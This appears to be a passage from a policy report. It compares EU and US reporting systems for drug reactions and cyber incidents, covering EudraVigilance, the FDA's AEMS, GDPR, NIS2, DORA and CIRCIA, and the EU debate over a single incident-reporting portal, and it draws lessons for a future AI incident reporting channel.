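Before the reform, companies had to send reports to the national authorities. They now file with EudraVigilance, which passes each report to the country concerned, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *European Medicines Agency new adverse drug reactions system to go live* explains. If a Danish company hears that its drug has injured a patient's liver in Spain, it files once and the Spanish authority receives a copy. According to EMA's *2018 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2019), the system rerouted 344,962 reports this way in 2018, or about 945 a day. It also forwards European reports to the World Health Organization, which national authorities used to do.

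Patients and health workers kept their old channels. They still report to their national authority or the drug's manufacturer, which sends the report on to EudraVigilance, according to EUPATI's patient guide *EudraVigilance*. This separation helped during the switch, when EMA took parts of the system offline for ten working days. ESMO's *Countdown to Launch of New EudraVigilance System* assured cancer doctors that they and their patients could report as usual.

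Companies sent 85% of the reports that EudraVigilance received in 2018, and national authorities sent the rest. The reform therefore tested merged reporting channels on organisations with a legal duty to report and staff to do it, so it is a better guide to how AI developers would respond to a single entry point than to how nurses or chatbot users would.

### More reports, but mostly of a new kind

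The figures below come from EMA's annual reports, except those for 2016, which are calculated from the growth rates EMA published for 2017.

| Year | All reports | From the EEA | From EEA patients | Patients' share of EEA reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 1.24 million | About 340,000 | – | – |
| 2017 | 1,471,596 | 543,548 | 90,358 | 17% |
| 2018 | 2,015,881 | 1,028,386 | 172,762 | 17% |
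| 2023 | 1,908,605 | 738,100 | 176,044 | 24% |
| 2024 | 1,757,524 | 633,662 | 127,329 | 20% |
| 2025 | 1,765,581 | 641,898 | 113,300 | 18% |

EMA attributes the 2018 rise mainly to non-serious reactions. Until the relaunch, only serious reactions in the EEA had to go to EudraVigilance, but afterwards non-serious ones did too. The rules for reactions outside the EEA also expanded, from unexpected serious cases to all serious cases.

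Reports of serious reactions in the EEA are the best test of whether the merger itself had an effect, because companies already had to report these reactions. EMA's *Report on pharmacovigilance tasks from EU Member States* (2019) counts about 290,000 such reports in 2015 and 424,000 in 2018, a rise of 46%. By contrast, all EEA reports roughly tripled between 2016 and 2018. The merger probably caused little of even the 46% rise, because EMA describes the growth as steady over the whole period and the new system was running for only the last 13 months of it. EMA also ran more training for people who file reports, and many countries ran campaigns encouraging patients to report.

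Patients' reports point the same way. EMA's 2019 report splits them by seriousness, using a different count from the one in the table:

| Patients' reports | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 37,428 | 60,558 | 51,114 |
| Non-serious | 14,450 | 45,456 | 193,048 |

Non-serious reports more than quadrupled in 2018, although patients had no new way to report. Authorities and companies were now passing on reports that they could previously have kept to themselves. Serious reports from patients fell by 16%.

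EEA reports rose by about 204,000 in 2017. EMA again credits the new system, but it ran for only the last 40 days of that year. At the 2018 pace, 40 days would account for about 75,000 of the extra reports. Either companies filed a large backlog at the launch, or much of the rise began before it.

Later years don't settle the question, because COVID-19 vaccines led to a surge in reports. Judging by its running totals, EudraVigilance received about 10.3 million reports on marketed medicines from 2019 to 2022, an average of 2.6 million a year. Reporting then fell, and by 2025 the EEA total was 38% below its 2018 level, although companies were still filing through the same system under the same duty. The UK's departure from the EU probably explains part of that fall, because it removed British reports from the EEA total.

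These figures don't show whether the under-reporting rate changed, because EMA's reports don't estimate how many reactions went unreported. Every country also switched on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The totals overstate the number of patients, since each update to a case counts as another report. In 2018, companies sent 1.71 million reports about 1.01 million cases.

### Quality, duplicates and speed

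Better reports were one of the aims. In a presentation on the launch, Domergue listed "improved quality and completeness" among the expected benefits. But EMA's annual reports give no completeness score like the one the Uppsala centre uses. They mostly record how much checking EMA did:

| EMA's work | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of possible duplicates assessed | 72,655 | 275,020 | 177,811 | 202,820 |
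| Combined reports created from duplicates | 48,111 | 133,635 | 121,929 | 106,666 |
| Reports with drug names recoded | 64,686 | 41,124 | 56,756 | 66,150 |
| Confirmed safety signals assessed | 94 | 82 | 114 | 60 |

Between 2016 and 2018, the number of possible duplicates that EMA assessed rose 2.4-fold, while reports rose only 1.6-fold. EMA may have searched harder, so this doesn't prove that duplicates became more common. Software also affects the results. EMA created twice as many combined reports in 2025 as in 2024 from about the same number of pairs, and EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) attributes this partly to a change in the matching algorithm.

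Since the reform, a doctor can still report the same patient's reaction to both the national authority and the manufacturer, which can create duplicates. EMA has had more success preventing duplicates from medical journals, which can arise when several companies sell the same drug and each reports the same published case. Since 2015, EMA has screened the journals for the companies through a central service, creating more than 58,000 case records. An AI authority could do the same with news stories, so that a developer and its customers don't all report the same article.

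The rerouting may also have saved time. Companies and national authorities have 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report a non-serious one. In 2025 companies met these deadlines for 80% to 97% of their reports, depending on the type of case, and authorities for 71% to 86%. If authorities were also slower before the reform, letting companies file directly would have removed a delay. But the 2018 annual report shows on-time rates only in a chart without numbers, so the size of any improvement is unclear. The deadline also runs from the day the sender receives the information, so these rates do not measure how long a patient or doctor waited before telling anyone.

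The database is mainly meant to reveal new dangers, and the gain there looks small. A "signal" is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a previously unknown reaction, or a known one in a new way. EMA's safety committee assessed 102 confirmed signals in 2015 and 114 in 2018, even though it had far more European reports to draw on by then. In 2025 it assessed 60. Fewer signals could mean safer medicines or stricter screening, so the decline does not show that the extra reports were useless. In 2018, EMA began studying whether non-serious reports helped it find problems.

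Giving companies access to the central database added almost nothing. From February 2018, companies selling certain medicines had to search EudraVigilance for signals and notify the authorities of any they found. By December 2025 they had sent 61 standalone notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has since dropped the requirement to send them.

### What Europe had before it merged

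EudraVigilance was already 16 years old when companies switched to it. EMA's safety committee audited and evaluated the new version before launch, and EMA's management board approved the launch date in May 2017. This gave companies and authorities six months to prepare their own software (Brennan, 2017, *EMA to Launch Revamped EudraVigilance System to Monitor Adverse Events*).

They also had a common electronic format, E2B, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards. E2B divides a report into numbered fields with fixed meanings, so a computer in one country can read a report written in another. In the current version, field C.1.5 holds the date on which the sender received its most recent information. To check whether a report was on time, EMA's software subtracts this date from the date the report arrived.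 The previous version kept the same date in field A.1.7, so participants have to convert their systems with every upgrade.

The fields use two shared vocabularies. The first, a medical dictionary called MedDRA, gives each reaction a standard term, so a search for heart attacks also finds reports of "myocardial infarction". The second is a list of medicines, which companies had to resubmit in a new format in 2014. By January 2019 it had 816,765 entries, because the same drug may have different names, strengths and manufacturers across Europe. An AI equivalent would need to identify both the product that failed and the model version it used, which the developer may replace without changing the product's name.

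The system still had problems despite this preparation. In July 2018 EMA moved EudraVigilance to a new login system, and a significant number of users had trouble logging in. That October, unplanned faults made the network for sending reports unavailable for 3.9% of the month, or about 29 hours. That is tolerable when the shortest deadline is 15 days. Under the 24-hour deadlines in some AI and cyber laws, a single outage of that length could cause every company with a report due that day to miss its deadline, unless the law allowed another way to report.

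A central database also concentrates sensitive information. The EU's data protection supervisor audited EudraVigilance in 2023. In response, EMA revised its rules on who may see the reports and told senders which personal details to mask. Reports of AI incidents may contain patients' records, private conversations and details of unfixed security flaws, so an AI database would need such rules from the start.

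### The American merger

The United States kept its systems separate for much longer. The FDA had one database for drugs and cosmetics, separate ones for vaccines, medical devices, human food, and tobacco, and two for animal products. According to the FDA, these seven databases handled about six million reports and cost about $37 million to run each year.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the FDA planned to add devices, human food and tobacco by the end of May. The FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years, nearly two-thirds of what the old databases would have cost. It also planned to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly, extending a step it announced for drugs in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the public can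 now search device reports going back to 1986, whereas the old device database covered only the last decade.

The FDA's announcement describes AEMS as a single platform for processing, searching and displaying reports after they arrive, but it doesn't describe a single form for doctors or companies to submit them. The vaccine system that the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still exists, and AEMS displays its data. Unlike Europe's change, which gave companies one place to file reports, AEMS mainly gives FDA staff and the public one place to look them up. This may make it easier to spot a problem that involves both a drug and a device, but it gives doctors little new reason to report one.

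A shared database also doesn't correct what companies put into it. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of American device reports. The researchers found that the FDA had let some manufacturers send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information, which led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

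## What do companies report under cyber breach laws?

A company that reports a cyber breach must describe a failure of its own systems, often within hours. This makes it more like an AI developer than a drug company is, because a drug company usually reports harm that a patient or doctor noticed.

### Trigger, clock, recipient and penalty

A breach law defines which events companies must report, to whom and by when, and sets a penalty for failing to report. California's law, which took effect in 2003, was the first in an American state. It required businesses that lost unencrypted personal data to tell the people affected, but not a regulator. By 2018 every other state had passed a similar law. The GDPR, which applied from May of that year, added a requirement to notify a regulator within 72 hours.

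Later laws extended reporting from lost data to disrupted services. The EU's first NIS directive, from 2016, covered essential services such as energy and hospitals, but it let countries set many of the reporting thresholds, so their incident counts were hard to compare. NIS2 replaced it and set stricter common deadlines. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also set stricter common deadlines for banks, insurers and other financial firms. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, required listed companies to disclose serious incidents to investors. A much broader federal law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), still has no final rule.

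| Law | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (2003) | Someone acquires unencrypted personal data | No fixed deadline at first | The people affected | Lawsuits by injured customers |
| GDPR (2018) | Any breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
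| SEC rule (2023) | An incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Investors, through a public filing | Enforcement under securities law |
| NIS2 (2024) | Significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | CSIRT or cyber authority | Fines under national law |
| DORA (2025) | Major IT incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Financial supervisor | Set by national law |
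| CIRCIA (pending) | Substantial incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Subpoena, then court action or loss of federal contracts |

The reporting deadlines are counted from different events. Suppose a bank notices a failure at 9 a.m. on a Monday and classifies it as major at 2 p.m. DORA requires a first notice by 6 p.m. that day. If customers' data leaked, the GDPR deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the bank's shares trade in New York, the SEC's four-day period starts when the bank decides that the incident is material, which it must do without unreasonable delay.

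### More notifications, for uncertain reasons

The GDPR has the lowest threshold of the European laws and produces the most reports. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts the average at 443 breach notifications a day across the EEA and the UK in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 162,000 in all. That is up 22% from 363 a day the year before. The figures are partly extrapolated, because some authorities supplied only part of a year's data and others publish none.

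Some of these notifications are precautionary. In September 2018 the UK's deputy information commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said his office was taking about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and that in roughly a third of them the caller decided, after talking to staff, that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. He said some organisations were over-reporting because they wanted to appear transparent or thought everything was reportable. Many of the callers who decided not to report would probably have done so if they had only had an online form and no staff to consult.

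The law firm DLA Piper describes authorities as "inundated", which is its own description rather than a measurement. The European Commission has proposed that companies notify authorities only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and that they have 96 hours to do so. This change is in the same package as a proposed EU reporting portal, and it would reduce the number of notifications even if the number of breaches stayed the same.

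Fear of punishment could raise or lower the number of reports, because a company may report a trivial breach to avoid being accused of hiding it, or keep quiet about a serious one to avoid an investigation. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025) found that notifications had grown only slightly, from 335 to 363 a day, and suggested that companies were becoming warier of reporting because of fines and compensation claims. A year later the number jumped, although fines totalled about €1.2 billion in both years. The firm said the cause was unclear but pointed to more cyberattacks, media attention and the new reporting duties under NIS2 and DORA.

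Neither explanation has been tested. The fines are also a poor measure of what a company risks by staying silent, because the largest ones punished other conduct. Meta's record €1.2 billion fine in 2023, for example, was for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. A mid-sized company that gives notice of a breach is more likely to face a claim from customers than a fine. Recent rulings on such claims are mixed. The EU's highest court accepted in 2025 that fear or annoyance can justify compensation, but only if the customer proves it, and Ireland's Supreme Court said that awards for distress alone should be "very, very modest".

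### What financial firms reported under DORA

DORA replaced separate reporting arrangements with a common law and a common template. The law was meant to harmonise and streamline reporting across finance, according to *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), an announcement by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. The European Supervisory Authorities, which are the EU's banking, insurance and markets regulators, published the first annual figures in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. About a third (1,056) affected more than one country, and about 8% affected more than ten.

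Only 10% of the 3,383 incidents concerned cyber security. System failures accounted for 51% and external events for 27%, with some incidents in more than one category. A portal for attacks alone would have received about 340 reports. The security-first AI channel that McGregor recommends would similarly miss incidents unrelated to security.

Reports also outnumber failures because each affected firm must file. One fault at a shared supplier can generate dozens of reports. In February 2025, a faulty storage component shut down the eurozone's main system for large payments for about ten hours. In April, a blackout cut off bank branches and card terminals across Spain and Portugal. Both events produced visible peaks in the monthly count of reports.

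Under certain conditions, DORA lets a supplier file one combined report for all its affected customers. An AI law could allow the same. If a faulty model misread scans in 200 hospitals, one report from the developer would save the authority much of the work of sorting through separate reports. But the developer might not know which patients were harmed, so the authority would still need the hospitals' accounts, linked to the developer's report.

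In the first year, reporting rates differed between sectors even though firms followed common rules. Banks reported an average of 0.57 incidents each, payment firms 0.23, and all firms 0.18. The European Supervisory Authorities warn against using these figures to rank sectors by risk. Banks and payment firms had reported major incidents under an earlier EU law since 2018, and customers notice at once when their services fail. Many small banks also share suppliers. In one small sector, a single firm raised the total because it applied the criteria differently from everyone else for much of the year. The regulators also suspect that banks under-report payment failures because staff do not tick every category that applies.

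The reports had gaps as well:

- For about 15% of the incidents that firms notified in 2025, no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. The regulators left these out, so the published total omits roughly 600 incidents.
- Almost 40% of the reports gave the cost of the incident as zero and another 10% put it below €1,000, although firms are supposed to include the time of the staff who dealt with it.
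- Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered.

Regulators accepted about 93% of submissions after basic checks, and planned to introduce automated checks in 2026. The submissions came from regulated firms with compliance departments, and the firms that filed the most had seven years' practice. An AI authority should expect worse data in its first year, regardless of how many portals it has.

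### The breaches that companies keep to themselves

These counts don't measure how many breaches went unreported. In 2022, however, the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and obtained a list of victims that didn't depend on victims' reports. FBI director Christopher Wray said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement.

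An under-reporting rate of about 80% is lower than the 94% in the median drug study, but it is more striking because a ransomware victim finds its files locked and a demand for money, while a doctor can miss a drug reaction. Nearly all of these victims must have noticed the attack and recognised it as a crime, so most of the missing reports were lost at the later steps, willingness and filing. However, many victims had no duty to tell the police, and some may have told a regulator instead, so the figure does not measure how many broke the law.

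*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of the news when the company disclosed the attack, and by about 3.6% when it had kept the attack secret. The paper concludes that managers withhold the more serious attacks. But investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself, which would make the withheld attacks look more serious than they were. The comparison also leaves out withheld attacks that nobody uncovered.

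If managers do withhold the worst cases, a regulator could receive more and more minor, precautionary reports without learning about the events it most needs to know about.

The SEC's rule shows how easily a threshold can affect what appears in the record. Companies must report material incidents under Item 1.05 of a public form. In the first months, several also used that item for incidents they had not judged material, apparently to be safe. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporate finance division, asked companies to put such voluntary disclosures under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events, and many did. A count of Item 1.05 reports alone would have shown a decline, although the legal duty had not changed and companies were still disclosing incidents to investors. An AI portal that accepted both mandatory and voluntary reports would need to label them separately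 from the start.

### Forty-eight American rules

American companies have complained about duplicate reporting for years, and two federal inventories show that there are many rules. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents across 22 agencies. In *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 117 cyber regulations for private companies. Of these, 48 regulations from 27 agencies require incident reports. The two inventories used different methods, so the higher figures do not prove that the number of reporting requirements grew.

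Fifteen of the 48 rules apply to finance and 11 to transport. No bank has to obey all 15, since they come from eight regulators with different responsibilities, but a large financial group may fall under several. GAO therefore calls the rules "potentially duplicative". It classified them by the type of report they require and did not track how many reports real incidents triggered. It acknowledges that classifying the rules took judgement and that another team might get different totals.

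The differences between the rules may matter more than their number. The DHS review found that agencies disagreed about what counts as an incident, what starts the clock and what a report must contain. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares three rules from agencies within DHS itself. An operator of a pipeline at a port could fall under all three:

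| Agency | Status | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | In force since July 2025 | "Without delay" | National Response Center |
| Transportation Security Administration | Proposed | 24 hours | CISA |
| CISA, under CIRCIA | Awaiting approval | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA |

The Coast Guard considered but rejected CIRCIA's definition of an incident, saying that the two rules serve different purposes. This reason has some merit because a harbour authority may need to stop a ship within the hour, while CISA wants to spot patterns across many victims. The Congressional Research Service adds that nobody knows how many facilities all three rules would cover, or whether harmonising them would lose benefits specific to each sector.

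Efforts to align the rules have mostly stalled. The 2023 DHS review made eight recommendations, including a model definition and model deadlines, but by May 2026 the department had reported no progress on them. A forum of regulators that had discussed the problem informally has been inactive since late 2024. Meanwhile, new reporting duties have continued to appear. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes regulations that will give government contractors 72 hours to report breaches.

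### CIRCIA and the fear of a flood

CIRCIA would be the broadest of the American rules. Congress passed it in 2022 after attacks on the software company SolarWinds and on Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier. Officials worried that voluntary reporting had left the government unaware of major incidents, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*. The rule that CISA proposed in 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, from dams to food. They would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

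Companies objected that the definition was too wide. The law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists a flood of low-impact reports among their main concerns. They repeated the warning at a series of online town halls that CISA held in June 2026, which Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, summarise. Under the proposal, an incident is reportable if it meets any one of four tests:

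- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- significant disruption to operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

The reporting duty can cover systems that are not themselves critical infrastructure. For example, an electricity company might have to report a break-in to its payroll system even if the power stayed on.

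The warning comes from companies that would benefit from a narrower rule, and no one has yet filed a report under CIRCIA that could confirm it, but the British breach line makes it plausible. At the town halls, CISA officials repeatedly asked for replacement wording and examples of incidents that should not count, but they did not promise any change.

CISA responded to complaints about the 72-hour deadline by saying that a company can send what it knows and add to it later. Participants also worried that a store of reports describing companies' systems and unfixed weaknesses would be a valuable target for attackers.

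CIRCIA includes an exception to avoid duplicate reports. A company need not report to CISA if it must already report substantially similar information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time, and that agency passes the report to CISA under an agreement between the two.

The proposed rule identified no existing requirement that met these conditions. Deadlines are one obstacle. Health privacy rules allow up to 60 days to report a large breach, and the SEC's deadline starts running only when a company has judged the incident material. GAO notes that CISA intends to look for a way to let financial firms satisfy both sets of rules with one report. The exception covers only reports to federal agencies, so even a generous final rule would leave some duplication with state reports, such as California's AI incident report.

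The final rule is more than a year late. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still there on 10 November. Such reviews can take 90 days, which would be until the end of December. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, another Wiley note, says that the text is not public and that it is unclear how much CISA has changed it. *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. Reporting to CISA remains voluntary for most companies until the rule takes effect.

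### Does duplication silence companies or only cost them money?

The evidence that reporting burdens companies is fairly good, although it comes mainly from the companies themselves. Industry representatives told GAO that gathering information for several agencies at short notice was difficult, and that reporting took time away from responding to the attack. The second complaint is important because the same few people usually do both jobs. CIRCIA would cost industry an estimated $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $400 a year for each organisation covered, though those that suffer an attack would pay much more than the average.

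The evidence that duplication stops companies from reporting is much weaker. GDPR notifications rose by 22% in a year when European companies' overlapping duties also grew, as DORA began to apply and countries were still putting NIS2 into national law. Attacks may have increased too, which would hide some deterrent effect from duplication. But DLA Piper suspects that the extra laws helped make companies more attentive, in which case duplication may even have increased notifications.

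Having to file a second or third report is also unlikely to explain why four in five of Hive's victims did not report to law enforcement at all, unless they feared that one report would lead to several more. A company that has just been attacked has stronger reasons to stay silent, such as lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price. CIRCIA's legal protections for reports address some of those reasons, but reducing the number of recipients would not.

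Duplicate reporting requirements probably deter voluntary reports more than mandatory ones. A bank that has just filed with three regulators may well skip a voluntary notice to CISA, because that is the only report it can skip without penalty. Small companies may also give up when they cannot tell which of several rules applies to them. In AI, many deployers are small, and reporting is voluntary for near misses and most control incidents. Merging channels could therefore bring in more reports of these events than of the serious incidents that developers must already disclose by law.

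## Why have EU governments opposed a single EU entry point for cyber incidents?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online portal through which companies could report cyber incidents and data breaches to any authority in the EU. In October 2026 the national governments rejected this in favor of one entry point in each country and an EU website showing companies where to report. The governments that led the opposition argued that companies already trust their national CSIRTs, that these teams help victims as well as collect reports, and that a central portal would be a tempting target for attackers. The law isn't final, because the European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position.

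### One portal, the same recipients

The portal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital laws set out in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). ENISA would build and run it. Companies would use it for reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and some narrower laws, such as those on critical infrastructure and electronic identity. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* gives the guiding principle as "report once, share many".

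ENISA would forward the reports without assessing them. Suppose a hospital discovers that an attacker has copied its patient records. It would file through ENISA's portal, which would send the cyber report to the national CSIRT and the breach notification to the data protection authority. Both would handle the case as they do now.

The portal would change little about what companies must report. NIS2's definition of a significant incident and its list of required information would both stay the same, according to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* by the law firm Kennedys. The only deadline change that Alston & Bird, another law firm, note is an extra day for GDPR notifications. The hospital's main NIS2 notification and its GDPR notification are now both due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, but the GDPR deadline would move to Friday. The hospital could still send both on Thursday,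 though it might have to answer two sets of questions. Slaughter and May ask whether the proposal is really "report once, share many" in the full title of *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting*.

The Commission explained the timetable and costs to governments on 13 February 2026, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). (National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council.) ENISA would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to build the portal, and would pilot it separately for each law added to it. The Commission would then assess whether the portal worked reliably and kept reports confidential. If it did, companies would have to use it after those 18 months. If not, that duty could start after 24 months instead.

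The Commission estimated that the portal would cost €6 million to build, plus €500,000 for each law added later, and would need eight full-time staff to maintain it. It estimated that a national platform covering only two or three laws would cost €150,000 to €1.5 million, or more if it was complex, and would need two to four staff. If all 27 countries built one, the total would be roughly €4 million to €40 million, with 54 to 108 staff. An EU portal would probably save less than a comparison of these totals implies, because some countries have already paid for their own platforms and would keep running them behind the EU portal.

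### Six governments object

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections on 5 March 2026 in a joint paper, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). These six countries have nearly two-thirds of the EU's population. Four countries with more than 35% can block this kind of law in the Council, so the six could have stopped the portal on their own. Governments had raised many of the same points before, and the Commission had responded to them in its slides three weeks earlier.

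The six governments argue that reporting an incident is part of getting help with it. A company that tells its national CSIRT about an attack may get advice on containing it from people who know its industry. The paper says the trust between companies and their CSIRTs took years to build and matters most to small and medium-sized companies, which are the most vulnerable to attack. It warns that moving reporting to EU level would undermine that trust and could delay the response to an incident.

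The Commission replied that the portal would be only a "tool/conduit" and that companies could still contact their national authorities directly. An authority could still give each report a case number and offer assistance. Countries could also connect their own platforms to the portal, so companies would keep using a website they knew.

The paper does not estimate how many companies report because they trust their CSIRT, and the slides do not estimate how many more would report through a portal. The calls to Britain's breach line suggest that staff affect what companies file, but that supports keeping a helpline, which an EU portal would not prevent. The governments' argument would be stronger if companies saw the portal as a substitute for calling their CSIRT. A company that had filed a report there might assume that someone would call if help was available.

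The paper says that most organisations operate in only one or a few EU countries. For them, an EU portal would complicate a process that already works, particularly where national law has its own reporting duties. About two-thirds of the major incidents that financial firms reported in 2025 affected only one country, which is consistent with this argument.

Even companies that operate across borders do not always have to report in every country. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in Ireland generally notifies only the Irish authority of a breach that affects people across the EU. A company with no office in the EU must notify the authority in each country where affected people live. An EU portal could therefore save far more work for an American start-up with customers in all 27 countries than for a Spanish hospital.

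The Commission again proposed adapting the portal to deal with the problem of national duties. Companies could fill in a report in stages, including any questions required by national law, and the portal could have built-in translation. This may not be simple for users, however. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, expected that a bank would log in to the regulator's tool, move to an EU portal screen, and then return. A bank that already files everything through the CSSF would gain little from the extra step.

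The six governments warn that one system holding incident reports from 27 countries would be a target for attackers, because it would reveal the weaknesses of companies and public bodies across the EU. They also worry about what would happen if it failed. Even a well-run system can fail. The network for sending reports to EudraVigilance, the EU's drug reaction database, was down for about 29 hours in October 2018, longer than the 24 hours that NIS2 allows for a first warning.

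The Commission said that the portal could pass each report to the national authority without keeping a copy, so there would be no central archive to steal and, in the Commission's view, no single point of failure. It also promised security audits. Alston & Bird explain that companies would have to use other channels if the portal went offline.

This design would remove the most valuable target but not all of the risk. Every new report would still pass through one system, and an attacker who controlled it could copy reports as they arrived. Without a central archive, authorities would also need another way to share reports. In the Council of the EU's compilation of governments' responses, also titled *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Luxembourg's CSSF asked how the EU's financial supervisors, or other countries affected by the same incident, would see a report that existed only in a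 Luxembourg database. If ENISA collected such reports from national databases, it would end up with a central database.

With separate national portals, an attacker who broke into one would see only that country's reports, but there would be 27 portals to defend, and some countries have far fewer security staff than others.

The governments' last argument is that reporting rules should be aligned before a portal is built. They want to map all the EU and national reporting duties first, then align deadlines, forms and national reporting addresses, and finally agree on common definitions and a common set of data. In their view, a portal built before then would put different rules on one website without making them any simpler.

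The Commission accepted part of this. In its slides, it called for common NIS2 forms that match those for DORA and the GDPR as far as possible, but it wanted to develop them alongside the portal. Experience in drug safety supports the governments' position, because companies and regulators already had a common electronic format when the EU centralised companies' reports. But the stalled American effort to align cyber reporting rules suggests that waiting is risky. A portal with a fixed launch date would at least give governments a deadline for agreeing on the form.

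The six governments proposed an information point instead of the portal, which ENISA would run and people could use anonymously. The underlying laws would not change. A small company with no lawyer might find the site very useful in the first hours of an attack, but it would still have to fill in the same forms.

### Support, with conditions

Not every government shared these objections. Luxembourg welcomed the EU portal, provided that it connected fully to existing national tools and that national authorities continued to receive and follow up reports. Its telecoms and energy regulator, the ILR, already has a platform called SERIMA that can handle reports from several sectors under several laws. Drawing on that experience, the ILR advised ENISA to plan for reports that reach the wrong authority because a company gave incorrect information or the system was misconfigured. It also doubted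 that ENISA could take responsibility for the security of the whole system when so much depended on its connections to national platforms.

Data protection authorities also supported the portal. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor repeated their support for a single entry point for breach notifications, according to CENTR's *EU policy update March 2026* (2026). These authorities may have less to lose than the CSIRTs because they mainly check whether a company protected people's data and told those affected, which depends less on a close relationship with the victim in the first few hours.

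Business groups mostly liked the idea of a portal but wanted more than the Commission had offered. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, called it "a positive step" in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). It also asked for a single form for all the laws and for better-aligned deadlines, because the current ones force companies to send updates before they have anything useful to add. AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, said that a single entry point would help but that the laws would still duplicate each other. In *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*, the trade publication Risk.net reports that financial firms also warned that the portal would not necessarily simplify their obligations. They have less to gain from a new portal because DORA has already given them a common form for IT incidents.

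CENTR, the association of the registries that run Europe's national internet domains, such as .de and .fr, took a position closer to that of the six governments. It saw value in a single entry point but argued against having one at EU level. These registries must report incidents under NIS2, so at least some of the portal's intended users preferred to deal with a national body.

Companies and governments therefore agreed that differences between the laws caused more trouble than the number of websites. The companies wanted the portal and common rules together, whereas the six governments feared that the EU would build the portal and never adopt the rules.

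### What governments agreed in October

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position replaces the EU portal with a national entry point in each country and an EU information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, it also includes provisions for a more harmonised reporting framework and for cross-border incidents.

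This goes further than the six governments' March paper, which only encouraged countries to merge national reporting addresses "where feasible". The table shows what each plan would mean for the hospital with the stolen patient records.

| Plan | Where the hospital would report | What would exist at EU level |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | ENISA's portal, possibly through a national platform | A portal that forwards reports |
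| Six governments, March 2026 | The CSIRT and the data protection authority, unless its country had merged the two channels | A website with guidance and links |
| Council, October 2026 | One national entry point | A website with guidance, plus rules on cross-border reports |

The Council's plan could save a hospital that operates in one country as much work as the Commission's would, provided the national entry point covers both cyber incidents and data breaches. It could also be easier to use, since its staff would know the national rules and speak the hospital's language. The American start-up with customers in every EU country would benefit much less, because it might still need to use 27 entry points unless the cross-border rules let it file once.

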